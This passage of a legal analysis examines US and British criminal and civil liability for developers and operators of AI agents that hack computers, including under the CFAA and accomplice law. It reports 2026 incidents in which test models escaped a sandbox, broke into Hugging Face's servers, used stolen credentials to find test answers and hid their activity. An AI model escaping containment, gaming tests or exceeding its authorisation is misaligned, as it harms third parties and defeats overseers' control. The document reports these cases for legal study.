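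Hawley has already sponsored a more cautious AI offence in the GUARD Act, which had reached the Senate's calendar by May 2026 (U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025)). As introduced, the act would make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it risks drawing children into sexual conduct. Recklessness, the standard Hawley used at the hearing, would suit the hacking bill better too. That standard would still cover a company that shipped its agents unchanged after its own tests showed that they broke into networks.

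Critics can also call "reasonable safeguards" too vague for a criminal law. The Supreme Court accepted a vague standard in *Nash v. United States* (1913), when it upheld criminal antitrust charges although defendants had to guess which restraints on trade a jury would consider unreasonable. But people in an old industry can judge what is reasonable by what others do, while developers have no settled practice for securing open weights. Galeotti objected to leaving innovators guessing about what could lead to prosecution, and this provision would do that unless Congress listed the safeguards or protected developers who followed a published standard.

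Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge over the agents' break-ins under current law, and he doubted that amending the law would help. He told Johnson that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral". Congress could address his concern by applying the same duty to any software that acts on its own, but that would expose many more programmers to prosecution.

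The burden on open research would be heaviest for those with the least money. A large company can pay for tests and lawyers, while a university group with a new model may decide not to publish it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they said expand defensive capability and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. The dispute matters for how strict a duty to test should be, but it doesn't show that there should be no duty, since testing is much less restrictive than a ban.

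Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worried about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) had complained more broadly that two of Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. The more specific problem for open-weight models is that American prosecutors could charge a releaser in California but could hardly arrest one in Beijing, and an American operator could download the Chinese model instead. The law would then burden American releasers without stopping anyone from getting capable weights. The operator provision avoids this problem because it would apply to anyone running an agent in the United States, whoever made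 the model.

### Britain's offence for tools made to produce child abuse images

The British government chose a different test in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term covers any program or electronic information "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. Model weights are electronic information, so they can qualify.

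Under this test, guilt depends on what the tool is for. A person who fine-tunes a general image model on abuse images and shares the result commits the offence even if nobody uses it, but the company that published the original model does not commit it merely because some users produce such images. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a later crime took place or that the supplier knew of one. The law therefore distinguishes whoever released the original model from the person who adapts its weights, which the American bill leaves unclear. It does little about general models that can produce the same images, and in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check them without breaking the law.

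Congress could write a similar offence for weights made or adapted for breaking into computers, but hacking tools are harder to classify. No private customer has a lawful use for a machine that produces child abuse images, but security firms break into networks every day with the owners' permission, and they could use the same fine-tuned model as a criminal gang. Britain already has a broader offence for hacking tools. Under section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act, anyone who supplies a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" for a hacking offence faces up to two years in prison. This test of belief puts security researchers at more risk than a test of purpose would.

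A purpose test also doesn't address the problem that Hawley and Murphy started from, because a rogue AI agent usually runs on a general-purpose model that nobody made or adapted for hacking. The British approach would cover a group that strips a model's safeguards and advertises it to criminals, but not the company whose ordinary agent broke into Hugging Face.

### Bills that shield developers who lack control

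Congress has been moving in the opposite direction on cryptocurrency. Representative Tom Emmer first introduced the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act in 2018, and Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden brought it to the Senate in January 2026. It would protect "non-controlling" developers, who have neither the legal right nor the independent ability to move users' assets, from being treated as money transmitters just because they wrote, published or maintained software. In July 2025 the House passed a version as part of the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on digital assets that was still before Congress a year later.

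All three branches of Section 1960 apply only to a money transmitting business, so a legal protection that extended to that statute would help a developer like Storm more than Blanche's memo did, and he could enforce it in court. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin objected in January 2026 that the protection would weaken the government's ability to act against money launderers. It wouldn't cover charges of money laundering or sanctions violations, which don't require the defendant to be a money transmitter.

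The shield and the Hawley–Murphy bill treat a loss of control in opposite ways. The shield gives a mixer developer more protection if he gives up the power to alter his software. An AI developer who publishes weights gives up the power to monitor or stop an agent, and under the bill a prosecutor could call that a failure to keep a reasonable safeguard. Congress could defend the difference by arguing that a mixer does only what its users tell it to do, while an agent may do something nobody asked for. That argument justifies a duty to test, before release, whether a model will attempt break-ins nobody ordered. But when a criminal orders the break-in, he is using the open-weight model as a tool, like a mixer, and the case for shielding a developer who no longer controls it is about as strong.

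## Whether a developer can be guilty of what an AI agent does

The three positions differ first on whose crime it is when an AI agent breaks into a computer, whether or not a human ordered it to. Existing law answers this in most cases, though often unsatisfactorily. The answer depends on what intent the CFAA requires and who counts as an accomplice.

### What the hacking statute requires

Four CFAA offences could cover an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. The table summarises them from the statute's text on the government site govinfo.

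| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intends the access | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit, for example |
| (a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knows of the transmission and intends the damage | 1 year, 10 if it causes serious harm, life if the offender recklessly causes a death |
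| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage | 1 year, or 5 if it causes serious harm |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, causing damage and loss | Intends the access | 1 year |

Serious harm includes losses of $5,000 in a year and interference with a patient's treatment. "Damage" means any impairment of data or a system, so an agent that only copies patient records would fall under (a)(2), while one that locks them could fall under all four.

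Each offence requires the defendant to intend either the access or the damage. The recklessness in (a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage. Someone who breaks into a hospital's server to look around and recklessly crashes it is guilty under that provision, but someone who recklessly lets a program enter the server is not, because he never intended the access. Congress chose this standard deliberately in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2). The Senate committee explained that it wanted to reach people with "a clear intent to enter" other people's files without permission.

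The charging policy in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors supports the same conclusion. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. They might show that he got past a password barrier or had received a written warning to stay out. They would rarely have such evidence against someone whose software acted on its own.

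A releaser is further from these offences than an operator because a releaser never accesses the hospital's computer. Of the four offences, a releaser might directly commit only (a)(5)(A), since uploading weights arguably does "cause the transmission" of a program or information. But (a)(5)(A) is also the one that requires intent to do damage. If it doesn't apply, prosecutors would have to charge the releaser with a part in someone else's break-in.

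### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was third-party software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. They used stolen credentials to look for the answers to the test they were taking. 葉 reports that about 1,200 agents took part and that they tried to hide their activity.

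Other companies then made similar disclosures. Anthropic reviewed its test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were offline. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, writes that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration when one of its models hacked another company, and that Google reported a comparable incident.

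In all these incidents, the company that built the model was also running it. That makes them easier to prosecute than any case likely to be brought against a developer that only releases a model's weights, yet former prosecutors still disagree about them. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the U.S. Attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the break-ins, and expected courts to have trouble attributing an agent's intention to its company.

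Cohen and colleagues develop the recklessness theory in more detail, arguing that a company disregards a known risk if it tells a capable model to exploit software, disables the safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside. They rely on *United States v. Morris*, the Second Circuit's 1991 decision on one of the first internet worms. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself too often and crashed machines at universities and military sites. The court upheld his conviction although he hadn't intended the damage and had given the worm no directions after releasing it.

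*Morris* helps prosecutors less than this suggests. Morris wrote his worm to get into other people's computers, so he intended the access, and the court held only that the government did not have to prove he intended the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to keep its models contained. The firm's other example is a civil suit in which a judge found it plausible that Porsche had intentionally accessed its customers' cars by sending them a faulty software update. The same difference weakens that example, because Porsche had at least chosen to send the update.

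The recklessness theory therefore needs a way to treat the access as intentional, and one option is to look at the agent's own behaviour. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* finds nearly all the elements of a CFAA violation in OpenAI's announcement, including intent, since the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's servers. It cites the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that courts should judge intent by how a system functions, without asking whether it has a mind. But even if a court agreed, the intent would be the software's, and nobody can prosecute software. The article concludes that OpenAI has a very good defence, since removing safeguards is the normal way to test a model's hacking ability.

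Paul Ohm treated the agent as an employee at the Senate hearing, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains why this fails under current law. Corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. The article gives the example of a struggling hospital that tells an agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. After some months the agent begins to inflate the bills it sends to the government. A human clerk who did this would be committing fraud, and the hospital could be guilty through the clerk. But here no member of staff knew, and at worst somebody was negligent in failing to catch it, so there is no wrongful intent to attribute to the hospital.

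A company that has seen its agents escape twice knows that they might escape again, so it is reckless if it takes no precautions. But it doesn't yet know that the next test will end in a break-in, let alone want it to. Elimu Kajunju, the lawyer who thinks companies can no longer plead ignorance, therefore went too far when he told Johnson that he would treat a repeat of these incidents as "at a minimum knowing". Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a company in this position to someone who keeps a tiger without locking the cage. The owner may well be responsible for what the tiger does, but that doesn't make him guilty of burglary if it enters a neighbour's house.

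Raj therefore has the better reading of the present statute. Zweiback's reading would apply to an operator who saw an agent break in and left it running, because the operator would then be choosing to let the access continue. That will happen less often than one might expect, since agents work so fast. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the intruders only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. A releaser would almost never be in the operator's position, because it cannot see or stop the agent.

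### Aiding a crime that nobody committed

Prosecutors would have to use 18 U.S.C. 2, the federal accomplice statute, to charge a developer who released an open-weight model. Section 2(a) covers aiding and abetting. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act that furthers the crime and intent to facilitate it.

Justus Rosemond went with two others to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyer took the drugs and ran, and someone in Rosemond's group shot at him. Prosecutors could not be sure who the shooter was, so they argued that even if Rosemond hadn't fired, he had aided the crime of using a gun in a drug deal. According to SCOTUSblog's *Rosemond v. United States*, the Court held that he was guilty on that theory only if he had "advance knowledge" that a companion would have a gun. This requirement was meant to ensure that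 he had a realistic chance to walk away.

Timing is often decisive for someone who releases a model. If she learns of a gang only after uploading the model, she had no advance knowledge when she acted. If she then publishes a new version, she has that knowledge beforehand, and prosecutors could quote another part of the opinion, which treats a person who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it as intending that crime.

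However, the Court expressly left open whether people who help only incidentally have the necessary intent. Its example, in a footnote, was a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". A releaser who keeps publishing is very like that shop owner, except that the shop owner sees his customer. The Court's later civil decisions on social media companies and gun makers lean towards acquitting both.

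Section 2(a) also requires that someone else committed a crime, though prosecutors need not name or convict that person, as the Congressional Research Service's *Aiding, Abetting, and the Like* (2014) notes. In one case described at the September Senate hearing, an AI model guided attackers towards the control network of a water utility, where they tried more than 2,800 logins. Someone could be guilty of helping those attackers even if nobody finds them.

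If an AI agent breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to, there may be no guilty person whom the developer who released the model could have helped. In that case she cannot be an accomplice, even if she knew that something like this would eventually happen.

Investigators may also be unable to tell whether a human directed the attack. The hospital's logs would show the agent's commands but not the instructions it had received, which would be on an unknown operator's computer. A ransom note would be good evidence of human direction. If the agent only copied some files and disconnected, a jury might reasonably doubt that anybody had told it to, and the releaser would be entitled to the benefit of that doubt.

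### Crimes committed through an innocent agent

Section 2(b) appears to solve this problem because it requires only one guilty person. The statute, as the First Circuit quoted it in a weapons-smuggling case, punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he or another person did it directly. The person who physically does the act may be innocent.

In a drug case decided by the Tenth Circuit (2002), the defendant, McGee, had used a courier who did not know she was carrying PCP. He argued that he could not be guilty of causing her to possess it with intent to distribute, since she had no such intent. The court disagreed, because McGee had the intent and had used her to carry it out. In *United States v. Heyman* (1986), the Second Circuit described a case in which two process servers had failed to deliver court papers properly. They then caused an unsuspecting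 court clerk to enter judgments against people who had never been notified. The process servers were guilty of an offence that only an official could commit directly.

Software fits this provision better than it fits section 2(a). The official note to the statute, reprinted by GPO (2011), refers to an "innocent agent or instrumentality", and a program is clearly an instrumentality. A defendant might object that the innocent agent has to be someone capable of committing the offence, as the clerk was. The Second Circuit mentioned such a requirement in *United States v. Ruffin* (1979), but that case concerned a law that applied only to people connected with certain publicly funded agencies. Anyone can commit hacking, so it is enough that the releaser would have been guilty if he had typed the agent's commands himself.

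The difficulty is that section 2(b) requires the defendant to act "willfully". McGee knew what was in the package and wanted it delivered. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the intermediary had a guilty mind, but they do have to prove that the defendant had one. A releaser who intends hospital break-ins, and publishes an agent that will carry them out, is guilty even if everybody who runs it is innocent. A releaser who merely suspects that some agents will misbehave has not willfully caused anything. The provision therefore doesn't cover careless releasers, who are the main concern of supporters of a new offence.

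### How prosecutors proved intent against earlier toolmakers

Prosecutors have convicted people under existing law for supplying tools to criminals, using evidence of what the suppliers wanted. The case closest to an open-weight release is that of Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer who wrote NanoCore. The program let its user control another computer remotely, which is useful to an IT department, but it could also steal passwords and turn on a victim's webcam. Hackers used it against tens of thousands of computers.

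Huddleston hadn't hacked anyone. He said at first that he had meant NanoCore for honest customers and had disabled the copies of people he caught misusing it. But he had sold it on a forum full of hackers. In July 2017 he pleaded guilty in Virginia to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting that he had intended customers to use his software maliciously. He received 33 months in prison.

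Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware attack. Three months later, agents arrested him in Las Vegas for helping to create Kronos, a program that stole banking passwords. He had worked on it when he was younger, and a partner had sold it. Prosecutors had his online chats and a recorded jail call in which he said he had written code that ended up in banking malware. He pleaded guilty to two of ten counts. In July 2019 the judge gave him credit for turning to lawful work and sentenced him to time served and a year of supervision.

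Vincent Ramos ran Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold modified BlackBerry phones for encrypted messages. Encrypted phones are legal, but Ramos told undercover agents posing as drug traffickers that he had made the phones "specifically for this". After that, the company could not credibly argue that it simply sold privacy to anyone who wanted it. The company could also erase a phone remotely after the police seized it. Ramos pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy and in May 2019 received nine years in prison.

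Ramos's sentence was much longer than the other two, which is unsurprising given that he kept serving traffickers month after month and helped them destroy evidence. His closest AI equivalent would be a company that sold hosted access to a ransomware gang. Huddleston's case is more worrying for open-weight developers, because NanoCore had lawful uses and he had made some effort to exclude criminals. But his admission of intent secured the conviction, and because he pleaded guilty, no appeals court decided whether selling such a program on such a forum would have been enough without that admission. None of these cases helps answer whether a developer can be guilty of what a rogue AI agent does, because Huddleston, Hutchins and Ramos all supplied people who meant to commit crimes.

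### A hospital break-in worked through

Suppose copies of an open-weight model, running as agents, enter a hospital's network with stolen passwords and lock its surgical schedule for two days. The hospital postpones operations and spends $400,000 on repairs. A person who did this deliberately could face ten years in prison under (a)(5)(A).

A criminal may have ordered the break-in, the agents may have exceeded a lawful order such as the survey of waiting times, or they may have had no operator because their owner had died.

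The table combines these with three releasers: a researcher who uploads the model once, a company that learns of earlier attacks and keeps publishing new versions, and a group that strips out a model's safeguards and advertises the result to criminals. The last column assumes that courts would count a releaser as the developer of an agent, though the Hawley–Murphy bill leaves this uncertain.

| Releaser | Origin of the break-in | Possible charge | Missing element | Present law | Hawley–Murphy bill |
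|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Criminal's order | Aiding, 2(a) | Intent to help | Not guilty | Guilty if she should have known the risk and her safeguards were unreasonable |
| Researcher | Lawful order exceeded | Causing, 2(b) | Wilfulness | Not guilty | Same |
| Researcher | No operator | Causing, 2(b) | Wilfulness | Not guilty | Same |
| Company | Criminal's order | Aiding, 2(a) | Intent to help | Probably not guilty | Guilty if its safeguards were unreasonable |
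| Company | Lawful order exceeded | Causing, 2(b) | Wilfulness | Not guilty | Same |
| Company | No operator | Causing, 2(b) | Wilfulness | Not guilty | Same |
| Group | Criminal's order | Aiding, 2(a) | Perhaps proof that the criminal used its model | Guilty if prosecutors prove the link | Guilty |
| Group | Lawful order exceeded | Causing, 2(b) | Intent that agents break in unasked | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
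| Group | No operator | Causing, 2(b), or (a)(5)(A) directly | Intent that agents break in unasked | Guilty if it built or launched them to break in | Guilty |

When a criminal gives an AI agent the order, he is guilty, and the only question is whether anyone else is guilty of helping him. The researcher knew nothing about him and published her model before he had chosen a target. Under the bill, she could still be guilty if she had never tested the model, even though he would have removed any safeguards she added. That is hard to justify, because the hospital would have been harmed even if she had been careful.

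The company is a closer case, since it published its latest version knowing about the attacks. That alone would probably not be enough to convict it, because honest users get the same version. The answer would change if one of its engineers knowingly helped the gang get the agents working on hospital scheduling software, because the company would then have given the criminals help that it had not given everyone.

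The group's advertisement shows the intent missing in the other two cases, but prosecutors would still need to connect the group's model with this attack. Huddleston's customers installed NanoCore on their victims' machines, where investigators could find it, whereas an agent's weights stay on the operator's computer. The advertisement is not enough by itself, because the general federal law against soliciting crimes covers only crimes of physical force. Prosecutors could charge a conspiracy instead if they found messages in which the group and a buyer agreed on an attack.

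The result is different when the agents exceeded a lawful order. Unless the operator saw what they were doing and let them continue, nobody committed a crime that a releaser could have aided. A company that read three reports of its model forcing logins unprompted, then published the next version without trying to correct the behaviour, would be reckless but not guilty, because no federal hacking offence punishes the reckless release of a model. The bill would fill this gap. The reports would prove what the company knew, and a jury would only have to decide whether it should have retrained the model first.

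The group's guilt is harder to determine. It wanted customers to commit break-ins intentionally, but this operator may have been a student who chose the model because it refused fewer requests. Prosecutors could argue that the group didn't care who carried out the attacks, but indifference is a weak basis for proving that it wilfully caused this one. If the group had trained the model to attack any hospital it came across, the argument would succeed, and the student would be in the same position as McGee's courier.

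If the agents have no operator, criminal liability depends largely on who started them and why. If the group launched them to break into hospitals, it is in a worse position than Morris, because it intended the damage as well as the access, and prosecutors would not need accomplice law. If the dead owner had ordered attacks on hospitals, the case is closer to ordinary misuse. If he had asked for something harmless, current law probably leaves nobody to charge. The bill's provision on operators would not apply either, because it covers someone who knowingly runs an agent. The only possible defendant would then be the researcher or the company, although neither had done anything worse than if an operator were still alive.

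### If a patient dies

States could prosecute some careless developers under existing homicide law. States generally punish a person who causes a death through recklessness, and some punish gross negligence, usually as involuntary manslaughter or negligent homicide. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant intended any crime or that anyone else committed one. If a patient died because the agents had locked the surgical schedule, a state prosecutor could avoid both obstacles that protect a releaser under the CFAA.

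The best-known death caused by an autonomous machine suggests how such an inquiry might go. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had built the driving system and was running the test, so it was much more directly involved in the death than someone who publishes weights would be.

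Someone who released the model would also have a strong argument about causation. Between the upload and the patient's death, a stranger turned the model into an agent, another person may have run it, and the hospital may have left a known flaw unfixed. Courts don't hold a defendant responsible for a death that was too remote or unforeseeable a result of the defendant's conduct. This defence would be weakest for a company that published the model unchanged after its own tests had shown it attacking hospital systems without orders.

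## Whether prosecutors would bring such a case

Existing law covers few releasers, but a determined prosecutor could still try to bring a case. Prosecutors charged the founders of Samourai Wallet six months after FinCEN staff cast doubt on part of the case, and both men pleaded guilty before any appeals court ruled on the prosecutors' legal theory. A releaser's risk therefore depends partly on what prosecutors want to do. In 2026, federal officials mostly talked about pursuing people who use AI to commit crimes. When state officials pursued an AI company itself, they nearly always did so in civil cases.

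### Federal signals in 2026

On 2 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, President Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to AI-enabled hacking. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists the statutes on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, and targets "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", including people who use AI agents to take data. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the targets as "individuals who use AI". Both descriptions cover an operator who sends an agent into a hospital's network, but not a releaser who has never touched that network. But prosecutors may charge people outside a priority, and the order gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court.

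Trump also ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. Prosecutors therefore have no equivalent of the registration charge they first brought against the mixer developers. The order did set up voluntary testing, in which the government uses a classified method to measure a model's hacking ability and may share the result with the developer. A company that published a model after receiving an alarming result could hardly deny knowing of the danger, which would help prove recklessness, though not intent.

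FBI director Kash Patel came closest to addressing open weights at a September hearing, where he told Senator Hawley that the bureau needed to pursue people who created rogue models intending to commit a crime. He also said, as Tucker reported, that "we can't be punishing people if they created something lawfully" and a criminal then changed it and passed it on. That reasonably describes a case where a stranger strips the safeguards from a published model, but it fits less well when a gang uses the model exactly as published. Patel also doesn't decide whom to charge, because the FBI investigates and Justice Department prosecutors bring the cases.

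Those prosecutors answer to Todd Blanche, who wrote the April 2025 memo on digital assets as deputy attorney general and has since become Attorney General. On 15 September he told reporters that "if anybody associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that", but added that he did not think the department's role was to regulate AI (Reuters, *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*, 2026). The first remark covers people who publish models, but it commits Blanche only to investigating crimes, and under present law most of these people haven't committed one. Two weeks later he opposed new AI laws, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). If Congress takes his advice, prosecutors will have to keep relying on the existing statutes, which make these cases difficult.

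No federal criminal investigation of the break-ins had become public by early December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, a civil agency that cannot prosecute anyone, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

### What could override federal restraint

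Officials made these statements when no publicly known break-in by a rogue agent had killed anyone. If a foreign ransomware gang used agents built on an American open-weight model to shut down several hospitals, and patients died, the FBI couldn't arrest the gang. But the company that published the model would have an office in San Francisco, employees whose messages investigators could search, and perhaps a test report that predicted such an attack. Prosecutors faced a similar choice over Tornado Cash, when they couldn't arrest the North Korean thieves but Roman Storm lived in Washington state. The administration's sympathy for AI companies also has limits. Tucker reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed giving the labs a "liability exemption".

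Investigators would first have to find out which model the gang used, and they might never learn this unless the gang boasted about it or the police seized its computers.

A single U.S. Attorney's office could also bring a case without the support of Justice Department leaders. The Manhattan office continued both mixer cases after Blanche's memo, but it was not defying him, because his office had agreed to the Storm trial. Department leaders would have another chance to object to a hacking charge, because department policy requires prosecutors to consult its computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA and to inform the Deputy Attorney General if the specialists advise against it. Prosecutors could avoid that step by charging wire fraud instead, but they would then have to prove that whoever released the model intended to defraud someone.

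A later administration may also take a different view. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from a crime to bring charges. If a gang used a published model in a break-in in December 2026, prosecutors could charge an accomplice until December 2031, almost three years after Trump's term ends. Party is a poor guide to what a future Justice Department would do about AI. Biden's first charged the mixer developers, but Hawley, a Republican, co-wrote the proposal to punish careless AI developers, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, co-sponsored the shield for cryptocurrency developers.

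Silverman reports in *Blanche Responds to Trump's Call to Investigate Democrats Over 'Lawfare'* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which gives them the power to issue subpoenas. Congress can't prosecute anyone, but its committees could obtain a company's internal messages and test results and publish them. Prosecutors in the mixer cases relied heavily on internal messages.

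### State prosecutors

State prosecutors don't need federal approval to bring charges. They enforce their own criminal laws, a Justice Department memo does not bind them, and the president cannot pardon the people they convict. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that the White House said was meant to protect AI companies from varying state laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statutes on hacking or manslaughter.

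Officials of both parties acted after the Hugging Face break-in. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, also a Republican, issued a subpoena over what he called the company's "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's Democratic attorney general served another at the end of September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware then opened an investigation, a year after approving OpenAI's for-profit restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). No state had announced criminal charges over the break-in by early December,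 and Florida's criminal investigation of the company arose from a shooting.

All of this concerned a company running its own model. For a developer that releases its model's weights, the greatest risk may come from Section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's hacking law, which punishes anyone who "knowingly and without permission" provides a means of accessing a computer in violation of the section. The sentence can reach three years if the victim's costs exceed $5,000. Like branch (C) of Section 1960, this offence depends on what the defendant knew, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the defendant wanted the break-in. Prosecutors could try this charge against a company that published a new version of its model after learning that a gang was using the old one against hospitals.

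The company would answer that "a means of accessing" a computer is something like a stolen password, and that it knew nothing about the particular break-in. A court would probably require knowledge of something more specific than a general risk. Otherwise anyone who published a program for testing network security would be guilty, since hackers also use those programs. The charge would be much stronger against a company that had helped one known gang.

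Prosecutors in other states would have more trouble getting a developer into court. States must return fugitives to one another, but a developer charged in Alabama for uploading a model from California never fled Alabama, so California's governor could refuse to hand her over. In 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to surrender a doctor whom Louisiana had charged with prescribing abortion pills to a patient there. A large company is easier to prosecute from another state, since it can appear through lawyers and pay a fine, but convicting the company would not send anyone to prison.

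### Civil suits over the break-in

Three civil suits over the break-in reached California's courts in autumn 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Four other nonprofits sued five AI companies on 12 November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

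| Plaintiff | Defendants | Legal basis | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | OpenAI | Unfair competition, relying on the state hacking law | An injunction and legal fees |
| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair competition | An injunction |
| California | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | An injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits |

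LASST's suit is the closest to a criminal case. California's unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on a violation of another statute, and LASST relies on Section 502. According to Lotz, the suit alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Bot Mutiny reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed its tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the company knew that its containment had failed, but not that its agents would attack Hugging Face next. That lack of knowledge could easily lead to an acquittal in a criminal trial. In a civil case, LASST needs only to show that its account is more likely true than not.

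Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to someone who releases a model, a hobbyist who removes its safeguards, and an operator. The plaintiff must still prove that the defendant did something unlawful, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability. Someone who only released the model would have much stronger arguments on those points than OpenAI has, because strangers would have built and run the agent.

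LASST has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in 2023, in a medical association's suit against an insurer. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued. OpenAI called LASST's case "completely without merit".

The state doesn't need to show an injury of this kind. Attorney General Rob Bonta also avoided the problem of intent by calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta can bring both criminal and civil cases, so his choice of a civil suit suggests he thought it would be easier to win, although he hasn't ruled out criminal charges.

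The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a judge counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If the judge instead counted each of a million users whom the company had misled about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That objection doesn't apply to the nonprofits' suit, which names five companies. Their complaint lists incidents including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

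*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" and said responsibility belonged to the people who "create and operate" them. OpenAI did both, but the creator and operator of an open-weight model are usually different people, and Bonta would have to decide which of them to sue.

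His public nuisance claim might work against a creator who no longer controls the product. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in houses built decades earlier. They no longer controlled the paint, but they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. A company that advertised an open-weight model for running unattended agents, after its own tests had shown the model breaking into networks, would face a similar argument. A researcher who only posted her weights, without promoting a dangerous use, would be much safer, because the paint companies were liable for promoting a use they knew to be hazardous.

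Civil suits can also produce evidence for criminal cases. California complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and a judge can now order the company to hand over more. If those records showed that employees had expected an attack and welcomed it, a prosecutor could use them. Records showing only carelessness would help the civil plaintiffs but barely change the criminal case.

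### The Dutch case against Alexey Pertsev

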